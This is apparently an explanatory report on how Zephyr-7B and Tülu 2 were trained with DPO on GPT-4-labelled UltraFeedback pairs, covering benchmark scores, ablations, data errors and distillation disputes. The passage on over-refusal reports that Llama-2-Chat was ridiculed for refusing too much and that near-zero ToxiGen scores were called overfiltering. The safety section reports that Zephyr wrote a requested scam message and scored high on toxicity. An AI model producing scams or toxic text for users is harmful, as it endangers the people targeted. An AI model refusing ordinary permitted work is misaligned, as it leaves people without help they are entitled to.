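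Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, reused Zephyr's settings for Tülu 2, a family of chat models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They call the low learning rate "required for stable and effective DPO training", but neither team published a failed run at a higher rate, so the claim rests on practical experience. The DPO paper had already given a low rate, one millionth for batches of 64 pairs, and Zephyr's team halved both the rate and the batch size. Lambert writes that people had spent most of those months trying to carry over recipes from PPO. He also suspects that something about the UltraFeedback data made DPO work better.

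### What Zephyr scored

Tunstall and colleagues used two benchmarks scored by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 160 questions in eight areas, in pairs of an opening question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, and GPT-4 judges whether the model's answer is better than one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The models in the table are now out of date, but their scores are still useful for comparing the training methods of 2023.

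| Model | Parameters | Last training stage | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-LM v0.1 | 7 billion | PPO | 6.19 | 87.8% |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 7 billion | SFT | 6.84 | – |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 7 billion | DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Vicuna v1.3 | 33 billion | SFT | 7.12 | 89.0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 70 billion | RLHF | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| WizardLM v1.0 | 70 billion | SFT | 7.71 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | undisclosed | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.4% |
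| Claude 2 | undisclosed | RLHF | 8.06 | 91.4% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.3% |

Zephyr drew attention for beating Llama-2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench. Meta had trained that model with a large amount of human feedback, and Tunstall and colleagues call it the best open model trained with RLHF. But Vicuna and WizardLM also beat it, after distilled SFT with no preference training. A high MT-Bench score therefore did not require DPO or PPO, and Zephyr's lead is weak evidence that DPO was a substitute for Meta's RLHF.

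On AlpacaEval, Zephyr scored slightly above GPT-3.5 and slightly below Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so these gaps could be chance. Tunstall and colleagues warn that AlpacaEval's questions may not resemble real use, and that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and models distilled from it. The score also depends on how the model generates its answers. Ivison and colleagues got a different score for Zephyr, 86.3%, in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, and Tunstall asked why on the paper's Hugging Face page. The team replied that they had always taken the most likely next token, whereas he had sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and that repeating the evaluation could shift a score by a point or two.

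Zephyr was weak at mathematics and code. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, Ivison and colleagues measured 28% for Zephyr, 59% for Llama-2-Chat-70B and 76.5% for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. On a test of short Python programs with ten attempts allowed, Zephyr solved 54%, about the same as Llama-2-Chat's 52% but far below GPT-3.5's 88%. The model's official description page, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, gives a GSM8K score of under 13%, taken from a public leaderboard with a different set-up.

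The team picked one example to show the DPO model's ability in mathematics, but it also shows the problem on a small scale. A company invests $8,000 in its first year and halves the amount each year after that. The SFT model gave the two-year total as $16,000, while the DPO model correctly gave $12,000. The DPO model then calculated the third-year investment correctly, as $2,000, but gave the three-year total as $12,000 again instead of $14,000.

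Tunstall and colleagues also say that DPO improved performance on academic tests, but their scores compare Zephyr with other teams' models, not with its own SFT stage. Zephyr's good result on one of those tests, TruthfulQA, is suspect because, as Interconnects points out, UltraFeedback contains some of the test's questions.

### The comparison with Xwin-LM

Xwin-LM was one of the few open models trained with distilled preferences and PPO. Zephyr beat the seven-billion-parameter version by 1.15 points on MT-Bench, but much of that gap could come from the base model and the SFT data rather than from using DPO instead of PPO. Xwin-LM used Llama 2 as its base, while Zephyr used Mistral. Zephyr scored 6.64 before DPO, and Mistral-Instruct, Mistral AI's own chat model, scored 6.84 with SFT only. Both scores are higher than Xwin-LM's after PPO.

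Xwin-LM's developers also published few details of their method and drew some criticism for it at the time. Their 70-billion-parameter model won 95.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, more than Zephyr and about as many as GPT-4. Developers of open models could evidently get a very good AlpacaEval score with PPO. The two results don't show whether PPO or DPO is better, since no pair of models differs only in the algorithm.

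### What each step added

Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways to separate the effects of the stages, running each stage for one epoch. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76% ± 1.63 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% ± 1.23 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.54% ± 1.44 |
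| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% ± 1.22 |

Without SFT, DPO produced a poor chat model. Tunstall and colleagues conclude that such a model cannot learn from the feedback at all, but their sample suggests that the problem was formatting. Asked a riddle about overtaking the runner in second place, the model gave the same correct answer as the full Zephyr, but then failed to stop and repeatedly printed the markers that separate the speakers in a conversation. The DPO loss teaches a model to prefer one finished answer to another, and several answers from the base model may all be badly formatted. SFT teaches the format, including where an answer ends.

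SFT alone took the model to 6.64 on MT-Bench, only 0.22 below Llama-2-Chat-70B, and adding one epoch of DPO raised the score by 0.36. DPO had no measurable effect on AlpacaEval, where the gain of 0.42 points was about a third of the standard error of the score with or without it. Tunstall and colleagues nevertheless describe the increase as large on both benchmarks. They give no error for MT-Bench, but Lambert writes that differences as small as those among the team's DPO runs are often regarded as noise, and the gain of 0.36 is not much larger.

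The released model is stronger evidence for DPO. After three epochs of DPO it scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.60% on AlpacaEval, up 0.70 and almost five points from the SFT stage. The AlpacaEval gain is about three times its standard error. These scores are probably slightly inflated, because the team used one of these benchmarks to pick the best of several runs. The earlier α version, also trained with DPO, scored 6.88 on MT-Bench, so the gap between the two versions of Zephyr was larger than the gain from one epoch of DPO in the ablation.

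The most useful comparison is between the last two rows of the table, where both models were trained on the same highly rated answers. The model trained to imitate them got worse, by 0.45 on MT-Bench and seven points on AlpacaEval, although Tunstall and colleagues write that this extra SFT made no difference. The model trained with DPO, which contrasts those answers with rejected ones, improved or held steady. SFT on the chosen answers had not helped much in the DPO paper's summarisation experiment either. The best of four answers may be no better than what the model already writes, and imitating it copies its faults too. DPO only requires that answer to be better than the rejected one.

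Skipping the DPO paper's advice to run SFT on the chosen answers may therefore have been a good decision here. But the team did not test DPO after that step, and DPO might have recovered the loss.

### Why overfitting did not hurt the scores

After one epoch of DPO, Zephyr ranked almost all of its training pairs correctly, a sign that it was memorising them. Machine-learning teams would normally stop training at that point. Hugging Face published the full training log, which also covers pairs held out of training.

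| | End of epoch 1 | End of epoch 2 | End of epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on training pairs | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.005 |
| Loss on held-out pairs | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 83% | 83% | 78% |
| Average margin between implicit rewards on held-out pairs | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

The training loss fell abruptly whenever the model began a new pass through the same data, while the held-out loss rose. By the end it was above 0.693, its value before any DPO training. Yet the model still ranked about four in five held-out pairs correctly. (The small drop to 78% means little. All the accuracies in the log are multiples of 1/64, so each probably rests on only 64 pairs.)

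The loss can rise in this way because it depends on how confident the model is. Suppose a model ranks four pairs out of five correctly and one incorrectly, each by a margin of 1. Its average loss is 0.51. If every margin grows to 4, the loss on the correct pairs nearly vanishes, but the loss on the wrong pair rises to 4.02, which brings the average to 0.82 even though the rankings are the same. Zephyr had become overconfident as a judge of answers, but users and benchmarks evaluated only the text it wrote.

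That explains why overfitting need not have hurt, but not why the scores went up. One possibility is that the extra epochs moved the policy further from the reference model, toward answers that GPT-4 scores highly. GPT-4 graded both the training answers and the benchmark answers.

A later result fits this explanation. Hugging Face found a bug in its SFT code that had ended training early, and after correcting for it, got comparable results from a single epoch of DPO with β at 0.01. At that value, the log-ratios have to move ten times as far as at 0.1 to produce the same margin, so each pair keeps affecting training for longer. One pass with a weaker tie to the reference model worked about as well as three passes with a stronger one, so repeating the same pairs was probably not what mattered.

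The extra epochs were not always harmless. When the team ran SFT for more than one epoch, longer DPO training did lower the scores.

### Safety was left out

Tunstall and colleagues say they trained Zephyr to be helpful and did not consider whether it would produce harmful text or illegal advice. They left this to future work, saying that suitable synthetic data is harder to put together. Hugging Face reports on the model's page that removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful. It also warns that Zephyr is likely to produce problematic text if a user asks for it.

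When asked to write a scam text message, the SFT model wrote one that requested bank details. The DPO model also wrote one, but added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes. DPO did soften the answer to "I want you to roast me". The SFT model insulted the user's cooking and taste in music, while the DPO model offered constructive criticism about time management.

Ivison and colleagues measured the problem using ToxiGen, a collection of prompts designed to provoke hateful text about particular groups. They had each chat model continue 500 prompts per group and used a separate classifier to judge the output. The classifier labelled 64% of Zephyr's continuations toxic, compared with none for all three sizes of Llama-2-Chat, 0.5% for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 27.7% for the March version. A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 with no chat training scored 77.3%, so Zephyr's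 result was closer to that model's than to those of Llama-2-Chat or GPT-3.5.

DPO does not seem to be the cause. Tülu 2 used the same feedback data and nearly the same DPO settings, and the share of toxic outputs from its 7B model fell from 7.0% before DPO to 0.5% after. The SFT data are a likelier explanation. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, models trained from the same Llama 2 base on three different SFT datasets ranged from 7.0% to 39.9%. Lambert likewise connects Zephyr's score with the filter that removed refusals and disclaimers from UltraChat. The different base model may also have contributed, and no one trained a Zephyr without the filter to check.

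Lambert did not think a high ToxiGen score was a fault in downloadable weights. In Interconnects, he argues that developers should add filters to the chat service instead, and that a score below 0.5% almost certainly means too much filtering. This makes whoever deploys the model responsible for filtering. Llama-2-Chat had been ridiculed for refusing too much, so many users at the time probably welcomed a model that refused less. But Meta had trained Llama-2-Chat to be harmless as well as helpful, so comparing it with Zephyr on helpfulness alone leaves out part of what it was trained for.

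### The handbook and the TRL library

On 10 November 2023 Hugging Face released the Alignment Handbook, a public repository of scripts and settings for repeating both training stages. Full training required eight 80-gigabyte chips. The handbook also included a version for smaller budgets that used QLoRA, a technique that compresses and freezes the model and trains only a small set of added parameters. Because so few parameters change, QLoRA works with a higher learning rate. Hugging Face lists a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for its *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* model, ten times the original, and the model ranked 74% of held-out pairs correctly.

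Hugging Face kept adding recipes. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists several from early 2024, including a comparison of DPO with two of its variants, a coding assistant and a version of Zephyr based on Google's Gemma. SourcePulse's *alignment-handbook* lists the repository with 5,555 stars, which are bookmarks from users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Hugging Face's *H4 Alignment Handbook*, a page listing the models trained with these recipes, shows about 4,630 downloads for the SFT model and 17 for the DPO model trained from it. Researchers probably downloaded the SFT model more because they wanted a common starting point for testing their own preference methods.

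According to Ai2's *Camels in a Changing Climate*, a web page about Tülu 2, Zephyr's DPO settings worked straight away on Llama 2 models. Results on a much smaller model were less impressive. In *Question*, a thread on Hugging Face's site, eengad tested a two-billion-parameter Gemma that another user had trained with the recipe, and found MT-Bench scores of 4.22 after SFT and 4.35 after DPO.

The handbook's scripts call TRL, Hugging Face's general library for this kind of training. Kashif Rasul, a co-author of the Zephyr paper, contributed its DPO code. A user now supplies the name of a model and a dataset of preference pairs, and the library runs the training. Hugging Face's current documentation, *DPO Trainer*, still uses UltraFeedback in its example. The default β is 0.1, as in Zephyr. The default learning rate is 10⁻⁶, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the general training code underneath, so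 a newcomer gets a suitably low rate without having to know about the confusion of 2023.

By March 2026 people were downloading TRL three million times a month, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026). Two other popular training tools, Unsloth and Axolotl, are built on it. In a post about the same release, Hugging Face counted more than 130,000 public models trained with the library. These numbers overstate the use of DPO, because TRL offers more than 75 methods and, as with any software package, some downloads are automated. The short list of methods that Hugging Face promises to keep stable is a better sign of DPO's standing. It includes SFT, DPO, reward modelling and two newer reinforcement-learning algorithms, RLOO and GRPO, but not PPO.

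## UltraFeedback: preference labels bought from GPT-4

All of Zephyr's preference labels came from GPT-4, through the UltraFeedback dataset that researchers at Tsinghua University and several partners built. Zephyr's gains over its SFT stage could therefore come as much from GPT-4's judgment as from the DPO loss. Hugging Face's experiments can't separate the two, because every DPO run used GPT-4's labels.

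One early result shows that the labels were useful without DPO. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward model to their data and used it to train UltraLM, an older 13-billion-parameter chat model, with PPO. UltraLM's average win rate on three benchmarks judged by GPT-4 rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, slightly above Llama-2-Chat-70B's 67.7%. Scores on nine ordinary question-answering tests rose by only one point.

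### From prompts to pairs

The dataset has 63,967 prompts from six public collections. About 20,000 come from conversations that ChatGPT users shared online, and a similar number come from FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks. About 10,000 each come from UltraChat and from Evol-Instruct, a set of instructions that a language model rewrote to be harder. The rest are questions with false premises and questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

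Cui and colleagues wanted answers of uneven quality, so they assembled 17 chat models, from Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B up to GPT-4, and drew four at random for each prompt. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, such as Llama-2-Chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so answers in the same style could differ in quality. This made it harder for a model trained on the data to confuse style with quality. GPT-4 also graded the answers, so for about a quarter of the prompts it graded one of its own.

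GPT-4 read all four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer admits uncertainty where it should) and helpfulness. It was given a description of what each score meant and had to explain its ratings. In a separate request for each answer, it wrote a critique with advice for improvement and gave an overall score out of 10.

The following row is invented but has the dataset's structure. The prompt is "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?", but he won it mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect.

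| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: corrects the premise and explains the real reason | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 8 |
| B: says only that he didn't | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.50 | 6 |
| C: corrects the premise but gives the wrong year | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.75 | 7 |
| D: explains at length why relativity won | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 10 |

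If a team ranks the answers by average score, A is the chosen answer, and the team draws the rejected one at random from B, C and D. Converting the scores to pairs discards the size of the gap, so DPO treats A over C, a difference of one point, the same as A over D, a difference of more than three. If the team ranks by overall score instead, D is the chosen answer, and the model learns to go along with a false premise.

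### The tens that should have been low

D's score of 10 is modelled on a real error in UltraFeedback. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the dataset by score and found bad answers with the top mark of 10, even though GPT-4's written critiques of them were highly negative. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples and reported it.

The fault affected Zephyr. The Zephyr paper describes choosing the answer with the highest average score, but according to Argilla, the training pairs came from the overall scores that accompanied the critiques. When Argilla made new pairs using the average of the four criteria, the chosen answer changed for about half of the prompts. The 2,000 known errors are only 3% of the dataset, so they can't explain most of these changes. GPT-4's two ways of grading must often have produced different winners, though some may have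 been ties.

Argilla then trained Notus from Zephyr's SFT model, using Zephyr's recipe with the new pairs. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, compared with Zephyr's 7.34, and 91.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 90.6%. Both differences are small enough to be noise. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* says that Hugging Face ran its own experiment to check the new pairing.

Surprisingly, replacing half the chosen answers made little difference. One likely reason is that a second-best answer is still better than two of the other three, so even when GPT-4 picks the wrong winner, the better answer is still the chosen one in most pairs. DPO apparently didn't need very exact labels to learn from this dataset.

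Researchers at Ai2 discovered the overlap with TruthfulQA, and both Ai2 and Argilla published cleaned versions of the dataset. In the Hugging Face thread *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo asked the developers of one affected model whether they would retrain it on either one.

### How good a judge GPT-4 was

Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, so guessing would produce agreement a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, about as often as the students agreed with one another (55% to 58%). It matched the students' majority verdict 68.6% of the time.

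GPT-4 was less reliable at judging reasoning questions, which here included mathematics and code. It gave the PPO-trained model more losses and fewer ties than the students did. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results were closer to the students' judgments.

A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback also predicted human choices fairly well. Across four datasets with human labels, it was right 66.8% of the time, compared with about 60% for the best earlier open model with results on all four. Adding human data to the training set raised accuracy to 71.0%.

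### Fourteen datasets, one loss

The most direct way to measure the data's contribution is to keep the loss fixed and change the pairs. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this by training Tülu 2 13B with DPO on 14 preference datasets (counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately) and testing each result on 11 benchmarks in six categories. That model is long out of date, but the comparison still helps show the role of data in the first wave of DPO models.

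| Preference data | Who judged | Pairs | Truthfulness | Instruction-following | Safety | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 56.6 | 44.2 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | website visitors | 34,269 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
| HelpSteer | paid annotators | 9,270 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | paid annotators | 158,530 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
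| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 93.1 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 67.6 | 51.1 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of criteria | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 91.9 | 61.0 |

With the same loss, the average score ranged from 51.5, well below the SFT model's, to 61.0, depending on the dataset. DPO evidently did not guarantee improvement, and the choice of dataset mattered a great deal for an open team in 2023.

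UltraFeedback raised truthfulness by 12.7 points and instruction-following by 8.6, together about 85% of its total gain. Reasoning rose by 3.1 points and coding by 0.8. Factual knowledge and safety barely changed, and no dataset changed factual knowledge by more than a point. The instruction-following gain calls for some caution because two of its three benchmarks use a GPT-4 model as judge. The truthfulness score doesn't have this problem, and Ivison and colleagues used a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts.

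Anthropic's human-labelled data and UltraFeedback differ in much more than the labeller, so the scores of 58.1 and 61.0 don't show that GPT-4's labels were better. Cui and colleagues count an average of 95 tokens per answer in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 305 in UltraFeedback, and Anthropic collected its data earlier, from older models. AlpacaFarm, a research dataset with one set of human labels and one set of GPT-4 labels, allows a closer comparison. The GPT-4 version led to a slightly higher average than the human version, 56.9 against 56.2, with twice as many pairs.

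How the ratings were collected also mattered. HelpSteer, whose annotators rated each criterion separately, did as well as Anthropic's dataset with one-seventeenth as many pairs. UltraFeedback did 0.7 points better with the average of its criterion ratings than with its overall score. Some of its advantage therefore came from asking for separate ratings, which human labellers could also have given.

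Training on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from anonymous models, improved instruction-following almost as much as training on UltraFeedback's overall scores, but it made models much less safe. Ivison and colleagues suggest that visitors generally preferred more toxic answers. Visitors may also have disliked refusals, which could have lowered safety scores because one of the two safety benchmarks tests whether a model refuses the right requests.

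Ivison and colleagues also split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that had written the answers, taking 10,000 prompts for each group. Training on answers from strong models gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 58.1 for middling models and 57.5 for weak ones. The researchers infer that GPT-4's choices mattered more than the quality of the answers. But GPT-4 labelled all three groups, so the experiment could not show what would happen without its labels.

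### Borrowed judgment

These results support the unflattering view that open teams could skip the reward model and reinforcement learning because OpenAI had already done that work. OpenAI paid people to compare answers and used RLHF to train GPT-4. Tsinghua's team then only had to pay for GPT-4's preference labels, and Hugging Face trained on them with DPO.

The price difference was certainly large. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having GPT-4o grade answers to the 271,000 preference prompts for Tülu 3, a later Ai2 model, cost about $10,000, a tiny fraction of Lambert's estimate for human data. The account is weaker in assuming that GPT-4 judges well because of RLHF. The main reason might be its size and pretraining, and OpenAI's customers could not compare it with a version trained without RLHF.

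A small model could also learn only so much from a stronger model's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations as equal to or better than ChatGPT's own answers. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, but they closed little or none of the gap with it on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning that the imitation data did not cover closely. Adding more imitation data hardly helped, but using a larger base model did.

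That study used SFT rather than preference pairs, but Ivison and colleagues found a similar pattern with preference data, which greatly improved how the model answered but did not change its factual knowledge. Zephyr's knowledge came mostly from Mistral's pretraining, which GPT-4's labels could not replace. So the idea that Zephyr borrowed GPT-4's judgment applies best to the conversational style that MT-Bench and AlpacaEval reward, and much less to the other abilities a chat model needs.

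### Pairs from weak models

In 2025 Geng and colleagues tested whether open teams needed a strong judge. They proposed that a model can learn from a pair of answers that are both worse than its own, provided the chosen one is better than the rejected one.

In a toy experiment, a three-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 1.1. In both cases, DPO moved the model in the direction of the preference, far beyond any example in the data. Weak pairs can therefore improve a strong model, but a small bias in the labels can also grow into a large fault.

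The main experiment started from Tülu 3's eight-billion-parameter SFT model. In the original recipe, GPT-4o graded answers from models that included some with 70 billion parameters or more. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had a small model write every chosen answer and an even smaller one from the same family write every rejected answer, without grading the answers.

| Pairs used for DPO | Average of 11 benchmarks | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers |
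|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 | – |
| Tülu 3's original pairs, graded by GPT-4o | 63.0 | several, mostly much stronger |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 45.8 |

The best of the low-compute datasets matched the original, and generating its answers took about 6% as much computation. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the same Qwen pairs, its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave a score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule. The recipe also matched the original data on Ai2's OLMo 2, scoring 55.0 against 54.8.

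Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap between chosen and rejected answers reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. When the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion one, the student became worse than it had been after SFT, even though the chosen answers were excellent. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was making the student less likely to give rejected answers that were much better than its own.

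They also prove that weak pairs can help in a much simpler setting, a linear classifier. Its parameters form a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the correct one. If $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the better and worse teachers' vectors, scaled to length one, training moves the student on average in the direction

$$\theta_c - \theta_r$$

The part of this movement towards the correct vector equals the difference between the two teachers' cosines with that vector. For teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, the cosines are 0.59 and 0.31, so the useful part is 0.28, however good the student already is. The rest comes from the teachers' errors, which rarely align with the student's own errors in a space with many dimensions. If the student is 80% accurate and the space has more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would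 improve the student.

This removes the need for a strong judge at the preference stage, at least for models like Tülu 3, but the pipeline as a whole still depends on strong models. Geng and colleagues note that their student had already gone through SFT on stronger material, including human-written and GPT-4o answers. Alibaba and Meta had also preference-trained the small Qwen and Llama models, so the student may have learned indirectly from the judgments used in that training.

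The description "weak" is also accurate only on average. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the student (the Tülu SFT model) scored 31.2 and the 3B Qwen model scored 63.1, so in mathematics the student was learning from a better model. The gain on GSM8K from the Llama pairs is cleaner evidence, because the 3B Llama scored 75.7, slightly below the student's 76.0, and the student still reached 81.5 after DPO.

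In the strictest test, Llama 3.1 8B was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model, so every chosen answer was one it could already produce. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and fell to 63.2 when the preference was reversed. The gain was tiny, perhaps because Meta had already given this model extensive preference training. Weak pairs seem most useful for a model that has only had SFT, like the one Zephyr started from in 2023. An open team could therefore probably have achieved part of Zephyr's improvement without GPT-4's labels, though nobody has rerun the Zephyr recipe that way.

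### What the providers allow

Teams also had a legal reason to want independence. OpenAI's 2023 terms of use barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have had similar clauses. Tsinghua's team nevertheless released UltraFeedback under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, and Argilla advertised Notus as a commercial model. A contract normally binds only those who agree to it, so it is less clear what OpenAI could have demanded of someone who merely downloaded the dataset.

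By late 2026 the dispute had moved from small open chat models to Chinese competitors of the American laboratories. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported in October that there had been industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models, using large volumes of requests to extract their reasoning. It responded by preventing users from editing the conversation history, which makes the reasoning harder to extract, and by separating its older models from newer ones. As of mid-October, the US government had not put Chinese developers of open models on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, and had no comprehensive policy on distillation.

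The crackdown seems to have shifted the practice to other models as much as stopped it. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports, citing people with direct knowledge, that Chinese developers have turned to Google's models since Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output.

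It is hard to tell how much Chinese developers would lose without that output. Sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) expect both the chip curbs and the distillation crackdown to slow them down. The article forecasts that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot would need a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing. That is an estimate of the effect of the chip rules, not of losing access to a teacher model.

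## Tülu 2 at 70 billion parameters and the comparison with ChatGPT

In November 2023, a few weeks after Zephyr's release, Ivison and colleagues at Ai2 tried the same DPO recipe on a model ten times the size. They first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on about 326,000 examples, roughly a third of which were ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They then ran three epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback at Zephyr's very low learning rate. The largest model is called Tülu 2+DPO 70B, or Tülu 2 70B for short.

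Zephyr's settings might not have carried over to Tülu 2, because teams usually lower the learning rate as models grow, and Ai2 used a different base model, SFT data and DPO code. But Lambert, who worked on both models, wrote in Interconnects that the first 70B run to converge already performed very well, and that he had never had such luck before. This makes it less likely that Zephyr's results depended on a quirk of Mistral 7B or of Hugging Face's code.

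The run's three epochs took about seven days on 512 TPUv3 cores, which Google provided through a research programme. (Lambert speaks of several weeks, perhaps counting more than the training itself.) Zephyr had needed only a few hours. Ai2 had hoped to save money with QLoRA, which can fit a 70B model on a single 80-gigabyte chip. But at the SFT stage QLoRA scored 78.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 86.6% for full training, so the team never tried it with DPO.

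### Better chat, worse TydiQA

Each cell in the table gives the score before and after DPO.

| Size | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Average answer length in characters | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9% → 85.1% | 6.30 → 6.27 | 1,248 → 1,437 | 46.4 → 44.5 |
| 13 billion | 78.9% → 89.5% | 6.70 → 7.00 | 1,034 → 1,414 | 53.2 → 39.7 |
| 70 billion | 86.6% → 95.1% | 7.49 → 7.89 | 1,011 → 1,414 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

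In the 70B run, the first epoch added about five points on AlpacaEval, the second about four, and the third very little. Lambert admits the team kept the third epoch mostly on a hunch. On MT-Bench, only the two larger models improved, although Zephyr had gained 0.70 at 7B.

The big loss was on TydiQA, which tests question answering in a range of languages. Each question comes with a passage containing the answer, so the score depends more on understanding the language than on recalling facts. DPO lowered the 70B model's score by 17.8 points. SFT had already lowered it by nine from the base Llama 2 70B's 62.6.

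Ivison and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which were mostly English at both stages. Their explanation is plausible because the DPO loss does not directly preserve the model's behavior on answers that differ from those in the preference dataset. They suggested adding multilingual data but did not test whether that would help.

Longer answers may also have contributed to the drop in TydiQA scores. TydiQA measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference, so a model can lose points by putting a correct answer in a long sentence. The 7B model's AlpacaEval answers grew by 15% and its TydiQA score barely changed, while the two larger models' answers grew by 37% and 40% and their scores fell sharply. Three models are too few to prove the connection, but some of the lost points may reflect a change of style.

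### How people voted

In a blog post of 8 December 2023, Ivison and colleagues presented Tülu 2 as an open-source equivalent of ChatGPT. That month, in Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, Lambert also rated the 70B model at about the level of the original ChatGPT on average. But OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, and older and newer versions scored differently on some tests.

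The best evidence for the claim comes from visitors' votes in Chatbot Arena. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that ran the site, explains how it turned more than 130,000 votes into ratings. It used the Bradley-Terry formula on the scale familiar from chess:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two models' ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. The table lists these ratings alongside scores on the two benchmarks that GPT-4 judged.

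| Model | Last training stage | Arena, 7 Dec 2023 | Arena, 22 Dec 2023 | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | RLHF | 1153 | 1158 | 9.18 | 91.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | DPO | – | 1121 | 8.30 | – |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | RLHF | 1112 | 1117 | 8.39 | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | RLHF | 1106 | 1105 | 7.94 | 83.6% |
| Tülu 2 70B | DPO | 1105 | 1110 | 7.89 | 95.1% |
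| Vicuna-33B | SFT | 1093 | – | 7.12 | 89.0% |
| Starling-7B | online reinforcement learning | 1083 | – | 8.09 | 92.0% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | RLHF | 1069 | 1077 | 6.86 | 94.5% |
| Zephyr-7B-β | DPO | 1045 | – | 7.34 | 86.3% |

(Ai2 measured most of the AlpacaEval scores. Vicuna's comes from the Zephyr paper and Starling's from its developers.)

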